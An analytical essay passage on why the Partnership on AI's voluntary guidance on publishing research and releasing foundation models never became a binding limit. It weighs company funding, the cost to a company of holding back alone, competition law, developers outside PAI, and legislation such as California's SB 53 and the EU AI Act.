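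OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had people in the working group, but PAI's page lists no supporters from these companies. The reason could be disagreement, caution from their lawyers, or just that PAI collected quotations mainly from its own board.

### The case examples PAI planned

PAI intended to find out how the guidance worked in practice, and announced on its website that a group would apply it "through yearly case examples or analysis via a public reporting process". Such examples would have been the best available evidence of adoption, because a company would have had to explain what it did and what it found difficult.

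The Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* lists the six posts from this work, from the launch in October 2023 to advice for the European Union in November 2024. The others cover a workshop on open models, two publications on the supply chain and a workshop with MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. None of the titles suggests a company's account of using the guidance. The post addressed to the EU describes what the Partnership on AI learned from writing and revising the guidance, but gives no example of a company applying it.

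The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the Partnership on AI's guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry has a space where users can describe how they applied the guidance, but nobody had done so. This is weak evidence that the guidance went unused, because companies have little reason to fill in the form and may never have visited the website.

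PAI did collect accounts of how organizations used an earlier text, its framework on synthetic media, which covers AI-generated images, audio and video. The BBC, OpenAI and TikTok were among the contributors to the first set of case studies, according to Business Wire. That set came out in March 2024 and dealt with transparency, consent, and harmful and responsible uses. A later set dealt with how to tell viewers that they are looking at AI-generated material, according to an interview in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly*. Meedan, a nonprofit that supports the framework, also submitted a case, which appears on the same page as the Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*.

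PAI persuaded companies, including OpenAI, to write about their practices for its framework on synthetic media, probably partly because of what it asked them to discuss. A company can explain how it labels images without revealing much about its business, but an account of why it published one model and withheld another could expose its safety tests, commercial plans and disagreements. Organisations also signed up as supporters of the synthetic media framework, while the supporters of the deployment guidance were individuals who had given a quotation.

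PAI still publishes case studies on other subjects. Its *Resource Library* includes two from June 2026 on how IBM and EXL, a data and AI company, use feedback from their employees.

### What PAI measured instead

PAI originally promised case examples or analysis, and it did produce analysis. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a first progress report by Pratt and Tanjaya published in 2025, builds on the 2023 guidance and examines what companies disclose once people are using their models. PAI consulted more than 30 people or organisations and collected over 70 examples of companies and others documenting the effects of models.

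Pratt and Tanjaya concluded that model developers collect some of this information but generally do not share it. Developers with restricted models watch for people who break the rules, but there was little evidence that they published summaries of their findings. Anthropic's reports on how people use its models were an early exception. Pratt and Tanjaya also described "finger-pointing", in which each organisation expects another to do the reporting. Because developers were reluctant to share information that might reveal trade secrets or bring legal and market scrutiny, they suggested that governments consider rules where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest.

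A second report followed in April 2026. As Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, explains, it covers 13 developers and divides four reporting practices into 19 activities. The 13 include PAI's Partners Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates the progress of the leading developers and the rest separately:

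| Practice | Progress by leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use models | Significant | Limited or moderate (PAI's summary gives both) |
| Supporting and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and broken rules | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

The public now has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. Developers report sexual images of children, but outsiders don't know how common most other kinds of misuse are. The 2023 guidance asked developers to source labour responsibly, but they have published no research on the risk of abuse among workers in their supply chains. Developers of open models report less because they struggle to apply the available advice on reporting.

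These reports are the closest PAI has come to checking on the companies it advised. They cover reporting after release, so a company that ignored PAI's advice on withholding could still score well. They also do not examine why a company reports what it does. OpenAI might publish usage data because of the guidance, or to show customers that many people use its products.

Research by others suggests that such practical pressures matter more. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts* (2025) found that developers' own reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on the environment and bias was declining. Interviews also showed that companies often gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell a product or comply with a regulation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that developers became less transparent about foundation models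 in 2025, after improving the year before. PAI's baseline had asked for public reports on models' key ingredients, tests and limitations since 2023. If the guidance had strongly influenced developers, the improvement in 2024 should have lasted longer.

### How Partners released their own models

A company's releases are better evidence of whether it followed the guidance than its statements are, provided the guidance conflicts with the company's interests. On 23 July 2024, twelve days after PAI released its advice on open models, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at that point, which it presented as comparable with the best closed models. By PAI's questions about capability and scale, it would probably count as an Advanced model, like the earlier Llama models, so publishing it was compatible with the guidance.

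The question about real-world action makes it less clear whether Llama 3.1 was a frontier model, because Meta had trained it to use tools such as a search engine and a program that runs code. On a strict reading, this could make it one, in which case Meta went against PAI's advice by releasing the weights on the first day.

Meta did some of what PAI recommends for open models. It released Llama 3 under a licence that prohibits harmful uses, and it tested whether the model helped people significantly more with chemical and biological weapons than the internet alone, concluding that it did not. The model card for Llama 3.1 lists PAI among the groups in which Meta was active, but that is evidence of membership, not of following the guidance. Meta would have had reasons to run the tests anyway, since governments and critics were asking the same question.

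Meta also had a strong commercial reason to publish. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that day that selling access to models was not Meta's business and that he did not want the company to depend on a competitor's closed system. Meta had supported open release before PAI wrote its guidance and, judging by its public explanation, would have made the same choice without it.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is a better example of caution, because the company first tested how dangerous an altered version could become. But it judged the results by its own standard. The release may also have helped OpenAI win over programmers using rivals' open models.

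OpenAI's decision to restrict access to GPT-6 Astra also fits PAI's advice, but the company had done the same with GPT-3 three years before the guidance came out. A company that makes money by charging for access, as OpenAI does, gives up nothing by following PAI's advice to withhold weights.

| Release | Fits PAI's advice? | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Yes by capability, doubtful by real-world action | Meta does not sell access to models and wanted others to build on its own |
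| gpt-oss, 2025 | Largely, with tests beyond the baseline | OpenAI followed its own policy and was competing with other open models |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Yes, as to restricted access | OpenAI sells access to its models |

The two companies made opposite choices about their flagship models, and each choice suited its business. The evidence that PAI influenced such choices would be stronger if a company that usually publishes its weights withheld a model it wanted to release and cited PAI's advice as a reason. It would also help if a company that sells access published a model because PAI persuaded it that the added risk was small.

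### PAI's plan to record what organisations do

In July 2026, at the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, PAI announced two projects that could provide better evidence. The Global AI Progress Hub will be a website where organisations describe what they are doing to make AI trustworthy and what effect it has had. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess this information.

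Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, said that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack proof. This fairly describes PAI's own two documents, which contain plenty of advice for companies but no way for them to show that they followed it.

The early contributors PAI names are BBC StoryWorks, part of the BBC, and a series of meetings on AI for middle powers run by the think tank New America. Neither develops foundation models. PAI has invited organisations from several sectors, and how useful the website is for questions about release will depend on whether companies such as Meta and OpenAI take part and how candid they are. The organisations will supply the information themselves, and some of PAI's Partners are helping to pay for the work. PAI describes the annual report as independent and says a group from different sectors will guide its method. That should help if the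 group is willing to publish unflattering results.

The website could show that a release decision resulted from PAI's advice only if it recorded what the company had planned before consulting the guidance. PAI has not announced that it will ask companies for this information. It expects to open the website to the public in spring 2027.

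## Why neither document became a binding limit on release

A release rule binds developers only if someone else can penalise them for breaking it. Neither the 2021 recommendations nor the 2023 guidance gave anyone that power. PAI may not have wanted it, or the companies that help fund PAI may have prevented it. A company may also lose too much by holding back while its rivals carry on, and competition law may deter companies from holding back together. Governments may have made PAI's advice redundant. Several of these explanations could be true at once. One way to weigh them is to ask, for each obstacle, whether anyone could have stopped a release if it had been removed.

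### Advice that nobody could enforce

The Partnership on AI (PAI) never claimed to be writing rules. It offered its 2021 paper as a basis for further discussion and expected to revise it once researchers had tried the advice. It called its 2023 guidance a "living document". No company had to sign either text, and if PAI only meant to advise, the lack of a penalty is not a failure.

Voluntary advice can gain force when it is adopted by an organization that can enforce it. A footnote in PAI's 2021 paper gives an example. When journals wrote ethical guidelines for stem cell research, they followed the insights of an international society of stem cell scientists. Unlike the society, the journals could refuse to publish a paper. PAI hoped for something similar when it addressed recommendations to AI conferences and journals, but it warned that they would struggle to write consistent policies while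 researchers disagreed about which work was risky.

A company does not need a journal's approval to release a model, but a large customer could play a similar role by refusing to buy from developers who ignored PAI's guidance. For example, a health ministry might write PAI's baseline for Advanced models into a contract for a chatbot. Outside testers might then find that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses of a common drug, and the supplier might launch it with a hasty filter and no second round of tests. The ministry would struggle to prove a breach in court because the baseline sets no standard for how well a supplier must deal with such a risk. If the guidance set a maximum error rate on a named test, the ministry could cancel the contract when the chatbot exceeded it.

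The vague wording therefore mattered more than the voluntary status. It left anyone who wanted to enforce PAI's advice with little to enforce.

PAI had some excuse for setting no numbers. In July 2026, Finlay (2026) wrote in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that policymakers still lacked verified measurements and technical standards for AI. She compared their position to regulating road safety "without agreed speed limits, crash tests" or even a definition of a car. A number PAI chose in 2023 would not have been based on an accepted test. Even the UK government set no numbers that year.

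PAI's leadership has since called for a stricter condition on release than any in the 2023 guidance. In September 2026, Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay 2026) that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They were addressing governments and the United Nations, which could turn such a condition into a rule.

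Companies would have had to be willing to accept a stricter text, and in 2023 PAI did not ask developers to commit to anything.

### Access Now's departure and the companies' money

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. When it joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step, and that it wanted governments to enforce existing safeguards and create new binding ones.

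In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in PAI. It had not found that PAI changed its member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society groups systematically. Members also disagreed so much that PAI's publications were of little use to an organisation with firm positions. Access Now wanted companies to assess the effects of AI on human rights and governments to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It did not expect PAI ever to agree.

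In VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, answered that PAI had only two years of project work behind it and that changing an industry's habits takes time. She saw early results in some companies' choices, and mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes. She also cited work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved. This was weak evidence of influence, because entering a contest does not require a company to give up a product.

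Lyons explained that PAI decided case by case where its opinion would be most useful, and had chosen not to take a side on facial recognition. Among its members, the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers. PAI published an educational guide to the technology. Yet it had opposed using algorithms to decide which defendants should stay in jail before trial, a product its founding companies were not known for.

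VentureBeat also reported that PAI had done no research on how AI adds to the power of large technology companies. A week earlier, a US House subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, all founding members of PAI, were monopolies. PAI did have a project on sharing the wealth from AI more widely. It appears to have chosen subjects that wouldn't offend its funders, although a small staff with a mixed membership might have made the same choices to avoid long arguments.

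The Partnership on AI (PAI) now has fewer members that favor bans, because some of the advocacy groups that argued for them no longer belong. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch were members in 2020, but PAI's *Annual Report 2025* does not list them. It still lists the American Civil Liberties Union and Article 19, a group that defends free expression. PAI does not explain why the three groups are missing, so their absence is not evidence that they shared Access Now's complaint.

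The companies' money could influence the guidance without any threats. A draft that told developers never to publish certain weights would have upset Meta, and one that let outsiders block a launch would probably have upset every developer. Staff at the Partnership on AI (PAI) could foresee this and write something milder. PAI promises that its Partners will never "individually dictate" its decisions, but that promise does not limit the companies' influence when they all want the same thing.

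Two facts weaken this argument. Access Now resigned before PAI had published either document, so its letter is evidence about PAI as an organisation, not about how PAI wrote its advice on release. PAI also advised against immediately publishing the weights of frontier models, which a supporter of openness like Meta is unlikely to have asked for.

More importantly, independence from company money would not have given PAI any power. Seger and colleagues wrote stricter advice on open release than PAI did, and they still had to ask governments to enforce it. If PAI had been funded entirely by charitable grants, it could have published a tougher document, but companies would have been equally free to ignore it. Company funding is therefore a plausible reason for the mild wording but a poor explanation for the lack of enforcement.

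The companies could have created the enforcement themselves by signing a contract that let PAI inspect their release decisions and fine them. But the same companies that supplied half of PAI's money would have had to agree to this, and nobody has shown that any of them offered.

### Whether voluntary advice leads to law

PAI's best defence against Access Now is that voluntary practice helps legislators write binding rules, because companies find out what works and provide a tested model to copy. Access Now might accept this in principle, since it had also called ethical guidelines a first step. The two groups disagreed about how long that step should take and whether companies use it to delay binding rules.

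California provides the best evidence for PAI's side. Some developers began publishing safety policies voluntarily in 2023. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish such a policy and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company whose policy commits it to withhold any model that passes a certain danger level now risks a fine if it releases one. This meets the definition of a binding limit, although the company chose the limit and can loosen it later if it publishes its reasons.

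Legislators turned a voluntary practice into law fairly quickly, but they copied the companies' safety policies, which had danger levels that someone could check. They had less use for PAI's guidance, which told companies to have a policy on withholding models without suggesting what should be in it.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora asked the United Nations to build a common safety baseline out of existing texts, leaving each country to decide what to add. They cited the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the company commitments from the Seoul summit, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and technical standards from two standards bodies. PAI's guidance is not among their examples. They may have left it out because they were writing for governments, which prefer texts that governments negotiated, but its absence also suggests that it has little standing as a draft for law.

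### The price of holding back alone

A developer that delays or withholds a model can lose customers to one that does not. Suppose two companies have 50 customers each, and both have built a new model that needs three more months of safety work. Each keeps its 50 customers if both launch now or both wait. If both wait, they also avoid harm, and each values that as much as gaining ten customers. If only one waits, it loses 30 customers to the other, and the harm happens anyway.

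| | The rival waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Your company waits | 60 | 20 |
| Your company launches | 80 | 50 |

Your company does better by launching, whether or not the rival launches. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and end up with 50, although both would have preferred 60. PAI's advice does not change any number in the table. A fine worth more than 30 customers would make launching the worse choice in both columns.

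Developers have admitted to thinking this way. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The company said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment.

The example applies best to delaying a launch. A company that sells access to its models, such as OpenAI, gives up little by keeping weights private, while one that relies on wide adoption, as Meta did with Llama, gives up far more. The disadvantage of acting alone therefore explains why companies would resist a rule against early launches, and why open developers would resist a rule against publishing weights. It does not explain why closed developers never pressed for a binding rule on weights, which would mainly have restricted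 their competitors. Some of them may have valued open release for research, or feared that a regulator with power over weights would soon seek power over launches.

#### Open developers outside PAI

A rule among PAI's members would also not bind developers who never joined. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Zhipu in China and Mistral in France have all published the weights of capable models, and PAI lists none of them as Partners. It also doesn't list Hugging Face, the most important of the hosting services that PAI addressed advice to in 2024.

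DeepSeek's release of R1 shows how limited the influence of PAI's advice can be. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept its weights private. In January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which it presented as comparable to o1. It used the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. PAI's baseline for open models of this type includes a licence that prohibits harmful uses, so DeepSeek did not meet it.

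Mistral had done something similar in September 2023, before PAI's guidance came out. It announced its first model by posting a link to a file-sharing network, from which anyone could download the weights even if a hosting service refused the model. The licence did not restrict harmful uses, and Mistral acknowledged that the chat version had no moderation mechanisms.

In 2018 the Partnership on AI welcomed the search company Baidu as its first member from China and said this made the partnership "a little more global". Baidu left in 2020. According to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, the company blamed the high membership fees and its own finances, while outside experts thought rising tension between the United States and China mattered more.

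The fees alone are not a convincing reason. Wired had estimated that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars, and $300,000 would be about 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, although a company cutting costs may well drop small items first. According to IndiaAI, Baidu also said that it shared PAI's vision and was discussing whether to renew its membership. Baidu is not on the 2025 list.

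PAI has since recruited in China again, but not among model developers. In October 2025 it announced ten new members, including Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that advises AI companies on safety. PAI might reach Chinese developers indirectly through Concordia AI. It later added a law firm, a European research foundation, a library organisation, a body that develops AI tests and a trust concerned with the economic effects of AI. Several of the companies that publish leading models are still not members.

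These absences matter less than they may seem to. When PAI released its guidance in 2023, the best-known company publishing the weights of large language models was Meta, one of PAI's founders. IBM and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research laboratory, also publish weights and belong to PAI. Membership does not require anyone to follow PAI's advice, so DeepSeek and Mistral would not have been bound by it if they had joined.

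The absence of some AI companies from PAI matters more for what PAI could do next than for what it has done so far. If its members now agreed never to publish the weights of models above some level of ability, users could still download such a model from a company outside PAI. The members would lose influence, and the world would be only slightly safer. Each time an outside company releases the weights of a strong model, such an agreement becomes less attractive.

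### The risk of breaking competition law

Companies that agree to hold back a product together also risk breaking competition law. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, even if they are well intended. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had told its members not to bid against each other on price because cheap bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, and left that question to Congress. If PAI's members promised each other not to publish certain weights, a firm that had hoped to build on those weights could make a similar complaint. The law is less of an obstacle when one company decides by itself to follow published advice, or when a government orders all of them to wait. Competition law is therefore a reason for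 PAI not to organise a joint promise, but companies can still follow its guidance individually. In 2021 PAI defended its light approach as flexible and less burdensome, not as a way to avoid lawsuits.

### What companies and governments did instead

Companies had already made other promises by the time PAI published its deployment guidance. In July 2023, seven of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, these were not binding and covered only future models more powerful than any then available. PAI set a similarly high threshold for its frontier type three months later. Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on the safety of the most advanced models. It gave the leading companies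 a smaller place to discuss safety, without the advocacy groups and universities that belong to PAI, but like PAI it can't stop its members from releasing a model.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to publish how they measured the risks of their frontier models. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said they had also committed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* names Zhipu among the signatories, and Mistral also signed. Governments had thus persuaded two open developers outside PAI to accept a clearer principle on withholding models than any PAI had asked of its own members. Each company still decided for itself when a risk was too great.

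Legislators then tried to set binding limits, but these were mostly vetoed or weakened. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta, all PAI members, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how dangerous their uses were. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to a milder one that California had passed after the veto.

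The companies' opposition to the bill is better evidence of their influence than anything in PAI's publications. They did not need to weaken a nonprofit's advice if they could argue directly against a bill. They gave respectable reasons, such as preferring one national law to many state laws, but a binding limit would have been more likely without their opposition.

The federal government was also reluctant to restrict openly published weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, to which PAI had sent comments, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted weights that developers had already published and, unlike the Dutch export controls on bird flu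 research, would not have delayed publication. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before most of it took effect.

The European Union went furthest by setting a binding limit. Its AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market, and the company can't refuse. But the Commission could only withdraw the developer's own offering, and would have trouble reaching copies of published weights that people had already downloaded.

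Companies and the US government returned to voluntary promises in September 2026, when six companies signed a White House accord, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reported that they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Only three of the six, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are on PAI's 2025 list. An auditor could discover that a company had broken its own release policy, which PAI cannot do, but the accord is voluntary.

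The same month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set industry standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and the model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. FINRA is private, but it can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and the law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it. An AI body would need the same legal backing, because otherwise a company that disliked a ruling could leave, as Baidu and Access Now left PAI. Congress may become more willing to provide that backing, since the Center for AI Safety reported in November that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who supported regulating AI.

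All this activity probably drew attention away from PAI's guidance, since a company with a small policy team will work first on the promises it has made to a president or prime minister. But the other instruments can't explain why PAI's advice was not binding in the first place, and most of them were no more binding than PAI's. They also can't explain why the 2021 recommendations didn't become a binding limit on release, because those recommendations came out two years before the first of these instruments.

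### Conferences and developers compared

The 2021 recommendations and the 2023 guidance had the same publisher and many of the same funders, and neither carried penalties, yet their audiences behaved differently. Conferences now enforce several rules that resemble PAI's, though most of those rules came from elsewhere. Developers have enforceable duties only where a government has imposed them. Factors common to both documents cannot explain this difference.

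| Possible explanation | Conferences | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| PAI's advice was voluntary | It was, but conferences enforce similar rules | It was, and nobody could enforce it |
| Companies help to fund PAI | They do, and many authors and reviewers work for them | They do, and they would have had to obey the rules |
| Holding back alone is costly | Cheap for the conference, costly for the author | Costly for early launches and for open developers |
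| Competition law deters joint promises | Little bearing on one conference's own rules | A real risk, but only for joint promises |
| Others had already acted | NeurIPS had, and its rules had force | Companies and governments had, mostly with voluntary promises |
| Someone can refuse | The conference can reject a paper | Usually nobody can stop a release |

The voluntary wording and the companies' money do not explain the difference well, because both were also present in 2021. Company influence was perhaps weaker then, since a rule on papers would reduce profits less than a rule on products. But even without any company influence in 2023, PAI would have had no equivalent of a conference to address its guidance to.

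The power to refuse and the loss from refusing together explain both outcomes better. When a conference rejects a dangerous paper, the author bears the loss, while the conference has thousands of other submissions and loses almost nothing. A developer that withholds a dangerous model loses the sales itself. Even a sincere company will find more reasons to release a model than a committee that has nothing to gain from it.

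PAI recognised that researchers compete too. But everyone who wants a paper in a leading conference has to accept the delay, so a conference can impose the joint restraint that the two companies in the example could not manage by themselves.

This comparison somewhat overstates the conferences' power over release. They most reliably enforce paperwork, such as the NeurIPS checklist, which takes little time and does not require anyone to withhold a result. They refuse papers as dangerous much less often, and an author can put a refused paper online that evening. Because conferences control only their own programmes, even their refusals are not fully binding limits on release. If they had tried to keep valuable discoveries from appearing anywhere, they might have failed, as PAI did with developers.

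AI developers have strong rivals and no gatekeeper, and other industries help to separate the effects of these two factors. Drug companies compete at least as fiercely, and being first to market with a new medicine can be worth billions. They still accept long delays because a regulator must approve a medicine before they can sell it, and their competitors face the same rule. In aviation, Finlay points out, governments founded an international agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules, and accident rates later fell dramatically. Rivalry did not prevent binding limits in either industry, because governments created regulators with the power to refuse. But rivalry helps to explain why companies rarely create such bodies themselves.

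The comparison with medicines is weaker for published weights. A country can seize an unapproved drug at its border, and the manufacturer needs factories, doctors and pharmacies to reach patients. A model's weights cross borders as a file. An American regulator could stop Meta from publishing a model, but Americans could still download a similar one from a developer in China or France. A national gatekeeper could control the launch of hosted models fairly well, because companies need customers and payments in its territory. To control open release, it would need similar rules in the other countries where developers publish capable models.
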